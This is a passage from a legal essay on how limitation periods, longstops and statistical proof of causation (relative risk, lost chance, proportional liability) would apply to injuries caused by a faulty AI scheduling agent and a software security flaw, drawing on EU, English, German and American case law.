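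Claims against the hospital have separate and often shorter deadlines. In 2010, a New York hospital took a chest X-ray of Lavern Wilkinson that showed a suspicious mass, and nobody told her. By the time she learned in 2012 that she had lung cancer, the deadline to sue over the X-ray had passed. New York changed its law in 2018, and a patient whose cancer a doctor negligently failed to diagnose now has two and a half years from discovery to sue, but no more than seven years from the error. If a court treated a wrongly postponed scan as a failure to diagnose, a New York patient in Case A whose scan was postponed in March 2027 could sue the hospital until March 2034 at the latest. That would cover every cancer in the example, although patients diagnosed in late 2033 would have only months to sue.

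The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers and deployers under federal product liability law. As introduced, it would give claimants four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it before then.

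### The European Union's two periods

The European Union's Product Liability Directive combines a discovery rule with a longstop. Article 16 gives the injured person three years to start proceedings, counted from the day they became aware, or should reasonably have become aware, of the damage, the defectiveness of the product, and the identity of the company that can be held liable. This is more generous than *Kubrick*, because a patient who knows about the cancer and the late scan, but has no reason to suspect faulty software, still has the full three years. The identity condition also helps where several companies built the agent, because a patient may identify the company that sold it two years before learning who supplied the model inside.

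Article 17 sets the longstop, which the directive calls an expiry period. The right to compensation ends ten years after the company placed the defective product on the market or put it into service, unless the injured person has started proceedings by then. For a substantially modified product, the ten years run from its release after the modification. The period becomes 25 years if the person could not sue within ten "due to the latency of a personal injury". The longer period does not apply to damage to property or data, so if a fault silently corrupts someone's family photographs for eleven years, that person has no claim under the directive.

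The 1985 directive, which still covers older products, has the same three-year and ten-year periods but no 25-year exception.

### LF v Sanofi Pasteur

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the 1985 time limits on 26 March 2026, in a case about a vaccine. A French employee, called LF in the court papers, received Sanofi Pasteur's Revaxis vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and polio on 20 March 2003. She developed persistent ailments from 2004. According to the Court's *Liability for Vaccines* (2025), doctors attributed them to an element in the vaccine after a muscle biopsy in 2008. The diagnosis was macrophagic myofasciitis, a muscle condition linked to traces of aluminium hydroxide. In September 2016, an expert report found that her condition had stabilised, but that nobody could conclude that the vaccine had caused it.

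LF sued in June 2020, alleging that the product was defective and that the manufacturer was at fault. *EU Judgment on Limitation and Long-stop provisions of the PLD* (Dilworth, 2026) describes what followed. A judge in Alençon dismissed the claims as too late, and the appeal court in Caen largely agreed in May 2022. France's highest civil court overturned that decision in July 2023, holding that in a progressive illness the three-year period cannot begin until the patient's condition stabilises. The case went to the appeal court in Rouen, which asked the Court of Justice whether LF could also sue for fault, whether the ten-year longstop was compatible with the right of access to a court in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and whether the three years started when the damage appeared or when it stabilised.

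Advocate General Laila Medina, who advised the judges, sided with LF on all three in June 2025. She would have started the three years at stabilisation and declared the longstop invalid for people with progressive diseases who could not assess their injury in time to sue. Her most practical argument, quoted in FRA's *CJEU Case C-338/24 [LF] / Opinion* (2025) from the EU's fundamental rights agency, is that a patient who has to sue before doctors understand the illness is likely to receive an unfavourable expert report, and then loses the case or is compensated for only part of the damage. Medina also rejected an argument from the Dutch government, the Commission and the Council that the Charter could not apply because no right remained after ten years. She replied that the loss of the right was what the Court had to review.

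The Court followed her only on the first question. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly case law digest April 2026* (2026) summarises the three answers:

- An injured person may sue the producer under ordinary national fault rules as well, relying on wrongful conduct linked to the product's lack of safety.
- The three years start when the person knew, or should have known, of damage that has definitively become apparent, of the defect and of the producer's identity. The later course of the illness is irrelevant.
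- The ten-year longstop is valid.

The Court rejected stabilisation of the illness as the starting point because its date is too uncertain. McCann FitzGerald's *When does the Clock Start?* notes the Court's concern that an illness may never stabilise, which could leave the longstop without effect. Linklaters adds that the date might coincide with the patient's death. For patients who cannot yet know how ill they will become, the Court pointed out that starting proceedings interrupts the ten-year period, and that the directive lets national law allow a second claim if the illness worsens. This answers Medina's point about incomplete compensation only where national law allows a second claim, and it does little for a patient whose first claim fails for lack of medical evidence.

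On these answers, LF's product claim looks hopeless, since she was diagnosed in 2008 and the ten years ended around 2013. Her fault claim may survive, because French law allows ten years from the stabilisation of a bodily injury and she sued less than four years after the expert's date. EU Law Analysis (2025) suggested before the judgment that she needed the fault claim because French law gives more time for it. The court in Rouen must make the final decision, and she would also have to prove fault there and overcome the report on causation.

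National law may keep such a starting point for its own claims. In an earlier vaccine case, French courts had counted the time to sue from the consolidation of a progressive illness. Sanofi Pasteur complained, and the European Court of Human Rights held in *Sanofi Pasteur v. France* (2020) that this did not violate the company's right to a fair hearing.

The answers matter for agents because Article 16 of the new directive uses almost the same words about awareness of the damage. A patient in Case A who learns of the cancer, the fault and the developer in 2031 should not wait to see how the treatment goes before suing. The first answer helps anyone who misses the longstop, because they can still bring a negligence claim for as long as national law allows.

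### When nobody could have known in time

LF had known of her illness for about five years when the longstop expired, but Hans Moor's rights expired before he had any symptoms. He worked with asbestos in Switzerland until the 1970s, learned in 2004 that he had mesothelioma, an asbestos cancer, and died in 2005. Swiss courts rejected his family's claims because the ten-year time limit ran from his exposure. In *Howald Moor v Switzerland* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights held that this violated the right of access to a court. It said that where science shows a person could not have known of a disease, the calculation of the time limit must take that into account.

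The Court of Justice declined to apply *Howald Moor* to LF, reasoning that damage from a progressive illness will probably become apparent within ten years. That factual assumption is wrong for mesothelioma, which often takes thirty years or more to appear. The ruling is therefore a weak guide to illnesses with no symptoms in the first ten years. Switzerland raised its longstop for personal injury to twenty years in 2020, and the human rights court found against it in another asbestos case in 2024. The European Union's new 25-year period might face the same challenge. It is long enough for most missed diagnoses, but an agent that runs a factory's ventilation badly could cause a disease that appears thirty years later.

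English courts need not follow the *LF* ruling, which came after Brexit, but Dilworth expects them to reach the same conclusions. The law may change before anyone tests this. The present ten-year longstop runs from the supply of the product. In its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025), the Law Commission, which advises Parliament on law reform in England and Wales, asked whether that period should be longer for latent harms and whether frequently updated software makes it hard to apply. The Commission opened a consultation on 8 October 2026. Its *Product liability* provisionally proposes to bring software and AI systems within the definition of a product, extend the longstop to 25 years for latent harm, and restart it after a producer substantially modifies the product. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report late that year.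 Parliament would then have to legislate, so an agent released in January 2027 will start out under the present English rules.

### Case A by date

Suppose Case A happens in Germany, where the new directive's rules apply. The agent postpones a patient's scan in March 2027, and in June 2032 doctors find that she has late-stage cancer. In April 2034, a hospital review finds that faulty software was responsible and identifies its maker. The patient had no earlier reason to suspect the software or its maker.

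| Date | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | Developer releases the agent; the ten years begin |
| March 2027 | Agent postpones the scan |
| June 2032 | Doctors find the cancer |
| April 2034 | Patient learns of the defect and the developer; the three years begin |
| January 2037 | Ten-year longstop ends her claim under the directive |
| April 2037 | The three years would have ended |
| End of 2037 | Ordinary German fault claim expires |
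| January 2052 | 25-year longstop, for latent injuries only |
| March 2057 | Absolute limit for German fault claims over personal injury |

The patient loses three months of the three years because the longstop comes first. If the hospital had published its review in 2038, she would have lost the whole claim under the directive without having had a chance to bring it. The 25-year period would probably not have helped her, because it depends on the latency of the injury. Doctors had found her cancer in 2032, and only the software's role stayed hidden. The directive's recitals support this narrow reading, since they describe the exception as one for symptoms that are slow to emerge.

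This is a serious gap for harm caused by agents. A person diagnosed with mesothelioma usually learns at once that asbestos is the likely cause, but nothing in a bowel cancer diagnosis points to a scheduling error. A court could read "latency" broadly enough to cover an injury whose cause nobody could have traced, but that would stretch the text. The exception does help a second patient, whose slow-growing tumour first appears in 2039. He has three years to sue from when he learns of the damage, the defect and the developer's identity, with January 2052 as the outer limit. After twelve years, though, he would struggle to prove that the postponed scan made any difference.

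German fault law gives claimants more time. They have three years from the end of the year in which they learned the relevant facts, or missed them through gross negligence, with an outer limit of thirty years from the act in cases of personal injury. The first patient therefore has until the end of 2037 to sue for negligence. In England, she would have three years from April 2034, possibly longer with a judge's permission, and no longstop would apply. In both countries, however, she has to prove carelessness.

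### Case B by date

The company in Case B cannot use the Product Liability Directive, so it has to rely on contract or general tort law, and the deadlines depend on which one it uses.

| Claim by the company | Period starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| English contract | Breach in 2027 | 2033 |
| English negligence, six years from damage | 2027 or 2031 | 2033 or 2037 |
| English negligence, three years from knowledge | 2031 | 2034 |
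| English negligence, longstop | Careless act in 2027 | 2042 |
| American sale of goods | Delivery in 2027 | 2031 |
| French general period, five years | Discovery in 2031 | 2036, within an outer limit of 2047 |

The American deadline is the strictest. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, a buyer has four years from delivery to sue over a broken promise of quality, whether or not the buyer knew of the problem. A company that received the faulty code in March 2027 would be too late if the attack came in April 2031. An express promise about how the goods will perform in future can avoid that result, but the contract can also shorten the four years to one. Courts have often applied these rules to software licences, but less readily to services that run on the supplier's own computers. An agent sold by subscription may therefore fall under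 the state's ordinary deadline for contract claims instead.

In England, the difficult question is when the company suffered damage. The developer would compare the flaw to the cracks in the Pirelli chimney, which existed long before anyone saw them, and argue that the company was worse off from the day it received insecure software. The company would rely on *Law Society v Sephton* (2006), in which the House of Lords held that the mere risk of having to pay out later was not yet damage. A flaw that may never be exploited looks more like that risk, which favours 2031 as the starting date. If the court chose 2027, the company would still have three years from discovering the flaw, but only for a claim in negligence, so it would have to show that the developer owed it a duty apart from the contract.

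### Which release starts the ten years?

Longstops were designed for products that leave a factory once. In *O'Byrne v Sanofi Pasteur* (2006), an earlier vaccine case, the Court of Justice held that a product enters circulation when it leaves the production process and enters a marketing process in the form in which the producer offers it to the public. That moment can be dated for each vial of vaccine, but a hosted agent is not supplied in separate units. The developer runs it on its own servers, changes it every few weeks and gives new customers access to whatever version is running that day.

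Suppose a second hospital subscribes to Case A's agent in January 2032. If the ten years run from the agent's first release, this hospital's patients have only until January 2037 to sue. If each subscription counts as a separate release, they have until January 2042. Buyers of a new machine get ten years from the release of that particular machine, even if the model is old. The directive defines placing on the market as the first time "a product" becomes available in the Union, but does not specify what counts as one product when every customer uses the same running software. No court has decided this yet. The second reading treats patients more equally and would also stop a developer from selling new subscriptions to a nine-year-old agent with almost no strict liability.

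Updates create a further difficulty. Under Article 4(18), a change is a substantial modification if it counts as one under EU or national product safety rules. Where those rules set no threshold, the change must meet two tests. It must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and it must change the nature of the hazard, create a new hazard or increase the risk. For an agent, the two tests give roughly the following results.

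| Change to Case A's agent | Do the ten years restart? |
|---|---|
| Developer repairs the calendar display | No |
| Developer installs a newer model for the same task, as its risk assessment foresaw | Probably not, even if the risk rises |
| Developer lets the agent cancel cancer referrals, which the assessment did not foresee | Probably yes |
| Agent gradually learns to give older patients later appointments | Perhaps, but on no clear date |

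The first test gives developers an incentive to write very broad risk assessments. A company that lists every upgrade it can think of in a 2027 assessment may prevent any of them from restarting the ten-year period. But a claimant in a negligence case could use the same document to show that the company foresaw the danger.

A worse problem arises when a small update introduces a new fault late in the agent's life. Suppose that a minor change in March 2037 makes the agent lose urgent referrals, and a patient dies in April. The developer still controls the agent, so Article 11(2) prevents it from arguing that the fault did not exist at release. But Article 17 does not mention control. If the change is not a substantial modification, the ten years ended in January 2037, and the right to compensation expired before the mistake happened. The 25-year exception doesn't help, because the injury was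 not latent. The family's best argument is that the update is itself software, and therefore a product that the developer first released in March 2037. The wording allows this argument, and a court that rejected it would free developers from strict liability for new mistakes in old agents.

American aviation law has a more precise rule for replacement parts. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 bars most claims against makers of small aircraft eighteen years after delivery, but a new part that allegedly caused the accident starts its own eighteen-year period. In *Caldwell v Enstrom Helicopter* (2000), a helicopter crashed after running out of usable fuel, and the families blamed the flight manual for failing to warn that the last two gallons in the tank would not burn. A federal appeals court treated the manual as part of the aircraft, so a revision could restart the period, but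 only if it concerned the manual's coverage of the fuel system.

By contrast, Article 17 appears to restart the ten years for the whole modified product. If the developer in Case A substantially expanded the agent in 2033, patients injured by a fault left over from 2027 could argue that they have until 2043 to sue. This would help them, but it might also discourage developers from improving old systems. A part-by-part rule avoids that effect and would work well for an agent's separate tools, such as its calendar connection. It works badly for the central model, because retraining can change millions of numerical settings at once, and nobody can identify which one caused a scan to be postponed.

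Both approaches are hard to apply to an agent that learns continuously. According to the directive's recitals, a modification through learning counts from the time it is actually made. An agent that adjusts itself slightly every night may pass the threshold over eighteen months without any single night's change being decisive, so a court would have to pick a date. The Law Commission's proposal restarts the longstop after a modification "by a producer". If the agent changes because it learns from a hospital's own bookings, the developer could argue that it made no modification.

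Negligence law avoids some of these difficulties because it bases liability on conduct. Each careless update is a separate act, so the English fifteen-year longstop for financial loss runs from the update that caused the loss. By contrast, in *Bell v Peter Browne* (1990), where a solicitor had failed to protect a client's share in a house, the Court of Appeal refused to treat the continuing failure to put this right as a new breach of contract every day. A developer that leaves the 2027 flaw in Case B's payroll system can rely on that decision. If it has promised regular security reviews, each review that misses the flaw may be a new breach with its own six-year time limit, so a careless review in 2030 could give the company until 2036 to sue.

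## What if the evidence shows only a probability that the agent caused the injury?

A patient in Case A who sues in time still has to prove that the postponed scan let her cancer reach a late stage. About 100 of the 150 patients with late-stage cancer would have had it even if they had been scanned on time. A tumour found in 2031 doesn't show whether a scan in 2027 would have caught it, so no doctor can identify the other 50, whose cancer reached a late stage because of the delay.

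### Whether a fault can cause an injury, and whether it did

Lawyers distinguish general causation, whether a certain fault or substance can cause a certain kind of injury, from specific causation, whether it caused this claimant's injury. Silicosis has only one cause, so answering the general question nearly settles the specific one. Cancer, however, can have many causes, such as genes, age and smoking. *Epidemiological evidence in law* discusses a South Korean Supreme Court decision which held that, for such diseases, a link between one risk factor and the disease does not by itself show what made a particular person ill.

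The evidence for such links usually comes from epidemiology. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a handbook for American judges, describes epidemiology as evaluating whether a population's exposure to a substance is associated with a change in how often a disease occurs.

The claimants in the Ninth Circuit's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1995) lost without a trial because they could answer only the general question of whether a drug can cause birth defects. They were two children born with shortened or missing limbs after their mothers took Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug. Their experts relied on animal tests, the drug's chemical resemblance to other suspect drugs, and a reanalysis of other scientists' data. All but one would testify only that Bendectin was "capable of causing" such defects, and the court rejected the remaining expert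 because he gave no scientific basis for his opinion. Judge Alex Kozinski held that the children had to prove that the drug had caused their own defects.

In Case A, general causation is easy to show because oncologists know that tumours can grow while patients wait. It could be harder to show for a less familiar injury, for example if patients claimed that an agent's badly timed reminders had made them anxious enough to need treatment.

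### Why courts ask for a doubled risk

The usual bridge from the group to the individual is the relative risk, or RR, which is the rate of illness among exposed people divided by the rate among comparable people without the exposure. In Case A it is 150 divided by 100, or 1.5. If N exposed people fell ill, about N/RR of them would have fallen ill without the exposure, which leaves an excess of N − N/RR. Dividing the excess by N gives the chance that the exposure accounts for the illness of someone picked at random from the group:

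probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

With a relative risk of 1.5, the probability that the agent caused the injury is one third. It exceeds one half only when the relative risk exceeds 2, so courts that apply the balance of probabilities came to ask for a doubled risk. Limb defects of the kind in *Daubert* occur in about one birth per thousand, so Judge Kozinski required evidence of more than two per thousand among mothers who took Bendectin.

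A federal court in California had already reasoned this way in *Cook v United States* (1982), a case about Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse, which some people developed after a mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976. The legal blog Tortini (2011) quotes the decision, which accepted a more than doubled risk as enough to prove causation, provided that the figure came from comparing people who had fallen ill after a similar interval. Insurance schemes in some countries also use a doubled risk to decide whether a cancer counts as an occupational disease, according to *Methods to recognize work-related cancer in workplaces, the general population*.

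Regulators can act on a lower probability than courts require. Judge Jack Weinstein, quoted in Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014), pointed out that an agency may ban a toxic substance even if the probability that it causes harm is very low, while a court must require more than 50 per cent. A health regulator could therefore order a hospital to switch off Case A's agent on evidence too weak for any patient to win compensation.

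The formula depends on some assumptions. Webster's *Relative risks, the probability of necessity, and attributable fractions* sets out conditions for estimating the probability that a disease would not have occurred but for an exposure, including that the exposure never protects anyone and that the analysis adjusts for everything else that matters. When he tested his method on simulated populations of about 500,000 people with a relative risk of 3, for which the simple formula gives 67 per cent, his estimates ranged from 68 to 70 per cent. The first condition seems safe in Case A, because a postponed scan could hardly protect anyone from late-stage cancer, but the second seems much less safe.

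### The rule in Case A

Suppose each late-stage cancer causes a loss of €300,000. With 150 cancers, each patient has a one-third chance of having been harmed by the agent, so every claim fails and the defendant pays nothing for about €15 million of harm. If doctors had instead found 250 cancers, the relative risk would be 2.5 and the probability of causation 60 per cent, so all 250 patients would win, including the 100 who would have been ill anyway.

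| Late-stage cancers found (100 expected) | Probability of causation | Harm done | Defendant pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 33% | €15 million | €0 |
| 200 | 50% | €30 million | €0 |
| 201 | just over 50% | €30.3 million | €60.3 million |
| 250 | 60% | €45 million | €75 million |

The 201st cancer alone costs the defendant €60.3 million, so both sides would spend heavily on experts whenever the relative risk was near 2.

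The 250 patients could lose in Germany, where a judge must normally be convinced that a fact is true. A 60 per cent probability ordinarily falls short of that. Without another rule to help them, German patients in every row of the table could lose.

Kozinski conceded that the doubling rule would produce unjust results, but thought that paying everyone who might have been affected would be unfair too. Lord Brown defended the ordinary rule in a UK Supreme Court asbestos case, *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011). A worker who loses a finger recovers in full if there was a 60 per cent chance that he would have worn protective gloves had his employer supplied them. Lord Brown called this rough justice for the employer, balanced by the cases in which workers with a slightly weaker claim get nothing.

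That balance depends on the cases being different. Accidents with gloves vary, so an employer will win some cases and lose others. But an agent that repeats one fault 10,000 times produces many claimants with roughly the same relative risk, so they would all win or all lose. A developer whose faults typically raise a risk by half would never pay damages.

### The doubts in *Sienkiewicz*

Enid Costello worked at a factory in Ellesmere Port from 1966 to 1984, away from the dusty factory floor, and died of mesothelioma in 2006. The trial judge found that asbestos at work had raised her risk of the disease by 18 per cent above the risk from the general atmosphere, from 24 to 28.39 cases per million. He dismissed her daughter's claim because the risk had not doubled. The appeal courts ruled for the daughter under a special English rule for mesothelioma, which requires only a material increase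 in risk. The Supreme Court therefore did not need to decide whether a doubled risk proves causation in other illnesses, and the justices' comments on that question do not bind later courts.

Lord Phillips was the most favourable to the test. He accepted its logic but called a relative risk just above 2 a tenuous basis for a finding, because the margin is thin and the underlying studies may be unreliable. Lord Rodger objected to the logic itself. In his example, 30 of every 100 brick workers develop dermatitis even if they shower after work, and 70 do if they cannot. A worker with dermatitis who had no shower is either one of the 30 who would have developed it anyway or one of the extra 40 who would not. The worker is more likely to be one of the 40, but in Lord Rodger's view this proves only a probability and not what actually happened to him. He wanted some further evidence about the individual,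 such as an illness that began immediately after the person took a drug.

Lady Hale made a similar point with taxis. If a town has twice as many blue taxis as yellow ones, a pedestrian is more likely to be hit by a blue one, but that does not prove the colour of the taxi that hit her. She added that judges routinely rely on hunches about what is likely, and that well-researched statistics are surely worth at least as much. Lord Mance thought that the law should not treat people as statistics, and Lord Kerr warned that epidemiological evidence could carry "a false air of authority".

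Lady Hale's point about hunches seems the strongest of these, and it weakens Lord Rodger's argument. An oncologist who testifies that a tumour of a certain size probably took four years to grow is also generalising from other patients. The difference between this testimony and a relative risk is how closely the other patients resemble the claimant. But Lord Rodger is right that a court shouldn't rely on the group figure alone when better evidence is available. In Case A, better evidence would include the size and type of each tumour and the length of each delay.

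English trial judges have continued to use the test. In *Jones v Secretary of State for Energy and Climate Change* (2012), a case about men who had worked at a smokeless-fuel plant in Wales, the High Court required those with lung cancer to show that their exposure had at least doubled the risk. American practice also leaves some room for judgment. In another Bendectin case, a 1997 decision that the British justices discussed at length, the Supreme Court of Texas called using a doubled risk a policy choice and declined to treat it as a litmus test.

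### Illness that would have come anyway

Some epidemiologists object to the formula itself. In *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, Greenland and Robins (1988) distinguish excess cases, which would not have occurred during the study period without the exposure, from the larger group of all cases to which the exposure contributed. Someone who would have fallen ill anyway, but later, belongs only to the larger group. Comparing the number of exposed people who fell ill with the number expected without the exposure reveals only the excess cases.

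In one of their examples, soldiers are exposed to radiation from a nuclear test, and 24 of them develop leukaemia within 20 years, six of those in the last five years. Suppose the radiation brought every case forward by five years. Without it, 18 soldiers would still have developed leukaemia within the 20 years, so the relative risk is 24/18 and the formula gives a probability of causation of 25 per cent. Yet the radiation hastened the illness of all 24. If it had instead caused six new leukaemias and had no effect on the other 18, 25 per cent would be correct, but the totals would be identical, so we cannot tell from them alone which happened.

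Höfler (2005) observes in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* that courts count something as a cause of an injury if, without it, the injury would have happened later. Broadbent (2011) concludes in *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation* that a relative risk above 2 is necessary to prove specific causation only under biological assumptions that scientists cannot confirm for the important diseases.

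The agent in Case A does its damage by causing delay, so the objection has some force. Suppose that 40 of the 100 patients who would have had late-stage cancer by 2033 anyway reached that stage two years earlier because of the postponed scan. The agent then harmed 90 of the 150 patients, and the true probability that it harmed any one of them is 60 per cent, not 33. But these 40 patients lost two years of better health, so their loss is less than the full €300,000. A court would know that each patient had probably suffered some harm, but not how much.

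Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) replies that epidemiologists can calculate the relative risk separately for particular periods after exposure. In another post, Tortini argues that anyone who wants to use a different model should still bear the burden of showing that a simple relative risk misleads. Splitting the period would help with the leukaemia figures, because a five-year shift might show up in the timing of the cases, but it does not always help. In another example from Greenland and Robins, an exposure halves everyone's remaining life, and under their assumptions the death rate is exactly double at every moment. Each period then shows a relative risk of 2 and a probability of 50 per cent, although the exposure shortened every life in the group.

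If the estimate of 100 expected cancers is sound, a court in Case A should therefore treat one third as the likely minimum chance that the agent harmed a patient at all. One third is still a fair estimate of the chance that the agent made the difference between a patient having late-stage cancer by 2033 and not having it.

### Compensation for a lost chance

A patient who cannot prove that an error caused her illness may still be able to prove that the error reduced her chance of avoiding the illness. If a court treats the lost chance as an injury in its own right, she can prove that injury on the balance of probabilities and receive compensation for her loss in proportion to the chance she lost.

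English courts have refused to award partial damages for a lost chance of avoiding physical injury. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a boy injured his hip falling from a tree, and a hospital failed to diagnose the fracture for five days. He was left with a permanent disability. The trial judge found a 75 per cent chance that this would have happened even with prompt treatment, and awarded a quarter of the damages for the lost 25 per cent. The House of Lords overturned the award. It treated whether enough blood vessels had survived the fall to save the joint as a question of past fact, already settled when the boy reached the hospital. The judge's finding meant that too few had probably survived.

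*Gregg v Scott* (2005) was a harder case because it concerned the future course of a disease. A doctor wrongly told Malcolm Gregg that a lump under his arm was harmless, and the resulting nine-month delay in treating his cancer cut his chance of surviving ten years from 42 to 25 per cent. Gregg lost by three votes to two. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that everything has a definite cause even if nobody knows it, and that the law deals with ignorance through the burden of proof. Lord Nicholls, dissenting, thought it irrational to give a patient a remedy for losing a 55 per cent chance of recovery but nothing for losing a 45 per cent chance.

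English law compensates people more readily for losing a chance of financial gain than for losing a chance of medical recovery. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), a theatre manager's breach of contract deprived an actress of her chance to compete in the last round of a contest, where 50 finalists were competing for 12 paid engagements. She kept the £100 that a jury had awarded her. On the same principle, a company whose agent missed a tender deadline might recover a share of the lost profit from the developer, if the contract allowed it. But a patient who lost a 40 per cent chance of recovery through the same kind of mistake would get nothing for that loss.

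Massachusetts took the opposite course in *Matsuyama v Birnbaum* (2008). A doctor failed for years to investigate a patient's stomach complaints, and the patient died of gastric cancer. The jury found that the doctor's negligence had deprived the patient of a 37.5 per cent chance of survival. It valued the full loss from his death at $875,000 and awarded 37.5 per cent of that, or $328,125. The state's highest court upheld the award but limited its ruling to medical malpractice, so in Case A the hospital might have to pay for lost chances while the developer did not. For decades, French courts have also compensated patients for lost chances.

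Under *Matsuyama*, a court subtracts the patient's chance of a good outcome after the error from the chance before it. In Case A, this would award too little if only patients who became seriously ill could sue. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 patients already had an early tumour in 2027. With scans on time, 100 of them would have reached a late stage, and with postponed scans 150 did. Each of the 200 therefore lost a 25 per cent chance of avoiding a late stage, worth €75,000. If only the 150 can sue, the defendant pays €11.25 million for €15 million of harm. The missing €3.75 million corresponds to the 50 patients who ran the same extra risk but did not become seriously ill. Those who did should instead recover a share of their full damages equal to the probability of causation, which is one third (50 of the 150).

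### Proportional liability

A more direct solution would make the defendant pay each ill person the full loss multiplied by the probability of causation. Rosenberg (1984) proposed this for toxic products in *The Causal Connection in Mass Exposure Cases*. With 150 cancers in Case A, each patient would receive €100,000 and the defendant would pay €15 million. With 250, each would receive €180,000 and the defendant would pay €45 million. Both totals equal the harm done, and liability no longer jumps at the 201st cancer.

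Shavell (1985) gave the economic argument in *Uncertainty over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability*. A company that expects to fall below the threshold every time has no financial reason to take care, while one that expects to exceed it may spend more on precautions than they are worth. If the company instead pays in proportion to the probability that it caused the injury, its expected bill equals the harm it expects to cause. In Case A, a test that prevented the fault would save the developer up to €15 million under proportional liability, but nothing under the doubling rule.

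Article 3:103(2) of the *Principles of European Tort Law* (2005), a non-binding model code written by a group of scholars, closely fits Case A. If an activity probably harmed some of a group of victims but nobody can tell which, the activity counts as a cause of each victim's damage in proportion to the likelihood that it caused that damage. The Dutch Supreme Court applied a similar idea to a single defendant in *Nefalit v Karamus* (2006). A smoker who had worked with asbestos died of lung cancer, an expert put the probability that asbestos was responsible at 55 per cent, and the employer had to pay 55 per cent of the damages. The court has since told judges to use this solution with restraint.

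The most obvious objection is that proportional liability pays people whom the defendant did not harm. With 150 cancers, 100 patients receive €100,000 each for an illness they would have had anyway, and the 50 whom the agent did harm receive only a third of their loss. The doubling rule has the same flaw once it is satisfied, since with 250 cancers it gives the 100 unharmed patients €300,000 each. But a stronger version of the objection survives this reply. If one adds up every euro that goes to the wrong person or fails to reach the right one, proportional liability makes larger mistakes:

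| Cancers found | Misdirected or missing money, doubling rule | Misdirected or missing money, proportional liability |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 million | €20 million |
| 250 | €30 million | €36 million |

This is a good reason to keep the ordinary rule for a single accident, where nobody expects the defendant to repeat the mistake. It is weaker when one fault has affected thousands of people, because the defendant's behaviour then depends on the total it must pay, and proportional liability gets that total right. The patients, who cannot know which group they belong to, might also prefer a guaranteed €100,000 to a rule that gives all of them nothing.

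Small claims are a separate problem. If the agent had caused only two extra cancers, 102 patients could each claim about €5,900, and many everyday risks would produce claims of this size. No one could be confident that the fault had caused the two cancers, since the number in a group like this easily varies by ten in either direction by chance. Requiring a minimum probability would exclude such cases. In *Nefalit*, the Dutch court indicated that a very small probability should normally lead to no liability and a very large one to full liability. A minimum creates a new jump in liability, but a much smaller one. If courts required 10 per cent, the amount the defendant owed would go from zero to €3.6 million when the number of cancers rose from 111 to 112.

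Trials might also become more expensive, because the exact relative risk would affect every award. With 150 cancers, lowering the estimate from 1.5 to 1.4 would save the defendant about €2.1 million, so its experts would dispute even small differences. Rosenberg proposed deciding such questions once for the whole group, through class actions and standard schedules of damages. That suits an agent's fault well, since all the patients depend on the same study. But it works only where the law allows effective group claims. Elsewhere, the costs of 150 separate trials could easily use up much of what the patients won.

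### Whether agents make the statistics better

Asbestos claimants often have to reconstruct from memory how much dust they breathed decades earlier. A hospital with a good record of its agent's decisions would know which patients had their scans postponed, by how many days, and by which version of the software. One of Lord Kerr's concerns in *Sienkiewicz* was that data from other people may not match the claimant's circumstances. The hospital's record would meet that concern, because the patients in the Case A study are the claimants themselves.

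Larger numbers also make the estimate more precise. If the figure of 100 expected cancers is reliable, 150 observed cancers give a relative risk of 1.5, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the usual allowance for chance) of about 1.3 to 1.8. A small hospital with 1,000 patients might find 15 cancers where 10 were expected. The relative risk is still 1.5, but the interval is about 0.8 to 2.5, which is compatible with both no harm and a more than doubled risk. A developer that supplies fifty such hospitals could combine their data, but the patients of one hospital would need access to the others' records to do the same.

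Detailed records also allow a court to divide the group. Suppose that 90 of the 150 cancers occurred in patients with short delays, among whom doctors expected 80, and 60 occurred in patients who had waited more than a year, among whom doctors expected 20. The relative risk is about 1.1 in the first group and 3 in the second. The 60 patients who waited longest could then prove their cases under the ordinary rule, because their probability of causation is 67 per cent. The defendant would pay €18 million, which is much closer to the €15 million of harm than the zero it pays when the court looks only at the whole group.

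The Ninth Circuit allowed for this kind of argument in *Daubert*. Judge Kozinski explained that a study with a relative risk below 2 could still help a claimant who had other evidence. For example, a study of smoking and birth defects might not have accounted for the effect of alcohol. A claimant who did not drink might find a relative risk above 2 by comparing only non-drinkers.

Lawyers may keep dividing the data until they get the number they need by chance. If someone split Case A's patients into 50 equal groups by ward or month, each group would have two expected cancers and three actual ones on average. Even if the fault had raised every patient's risk by exactly half, about nine of the 50 groups would show more than double the expected number by chance. Courts should therefore prefer divisions that have a medical basis, such as the length of the delay, and that the experts chose before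 seeing the results.

More data does not remove confounding, which occurs when the exposed people differ from the comparison group in some other way that affects health. Höfler explains that a direct comparison works only if the groups are exchangeable, meaning that each would have fared like the other if their treatments had been swapped. An agent rarely picks patients at random. It may have postponed people who often missed appointments, and they may be more likely to have late-stage cancer for other reasons. If doctors should have expected 130 cancers in this group, the relative risk falls to 1.15 and the probability of causation to 13 per cent. The agent may instead have postponed patients whose notes looked reassuring. If doctors should have expected only 70 cancers among them, the relative risk is 2.1, the probability of causation is 53 per cent, and all 150 patients would win.

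The estimate of 100 expected cancers is therefore likely to be the most disputed number in the trial. A good test would start with patients whose delay had nothing to do with their health, for instance because the agent mishandled every booking on days when two calendars clashed. Comparing them with patients booked on other days would come close to a randomised experiment. Hospitals that installed the faulty version at different times could provide a similar comparison. Both comparisons require records of the dates and version numbers.

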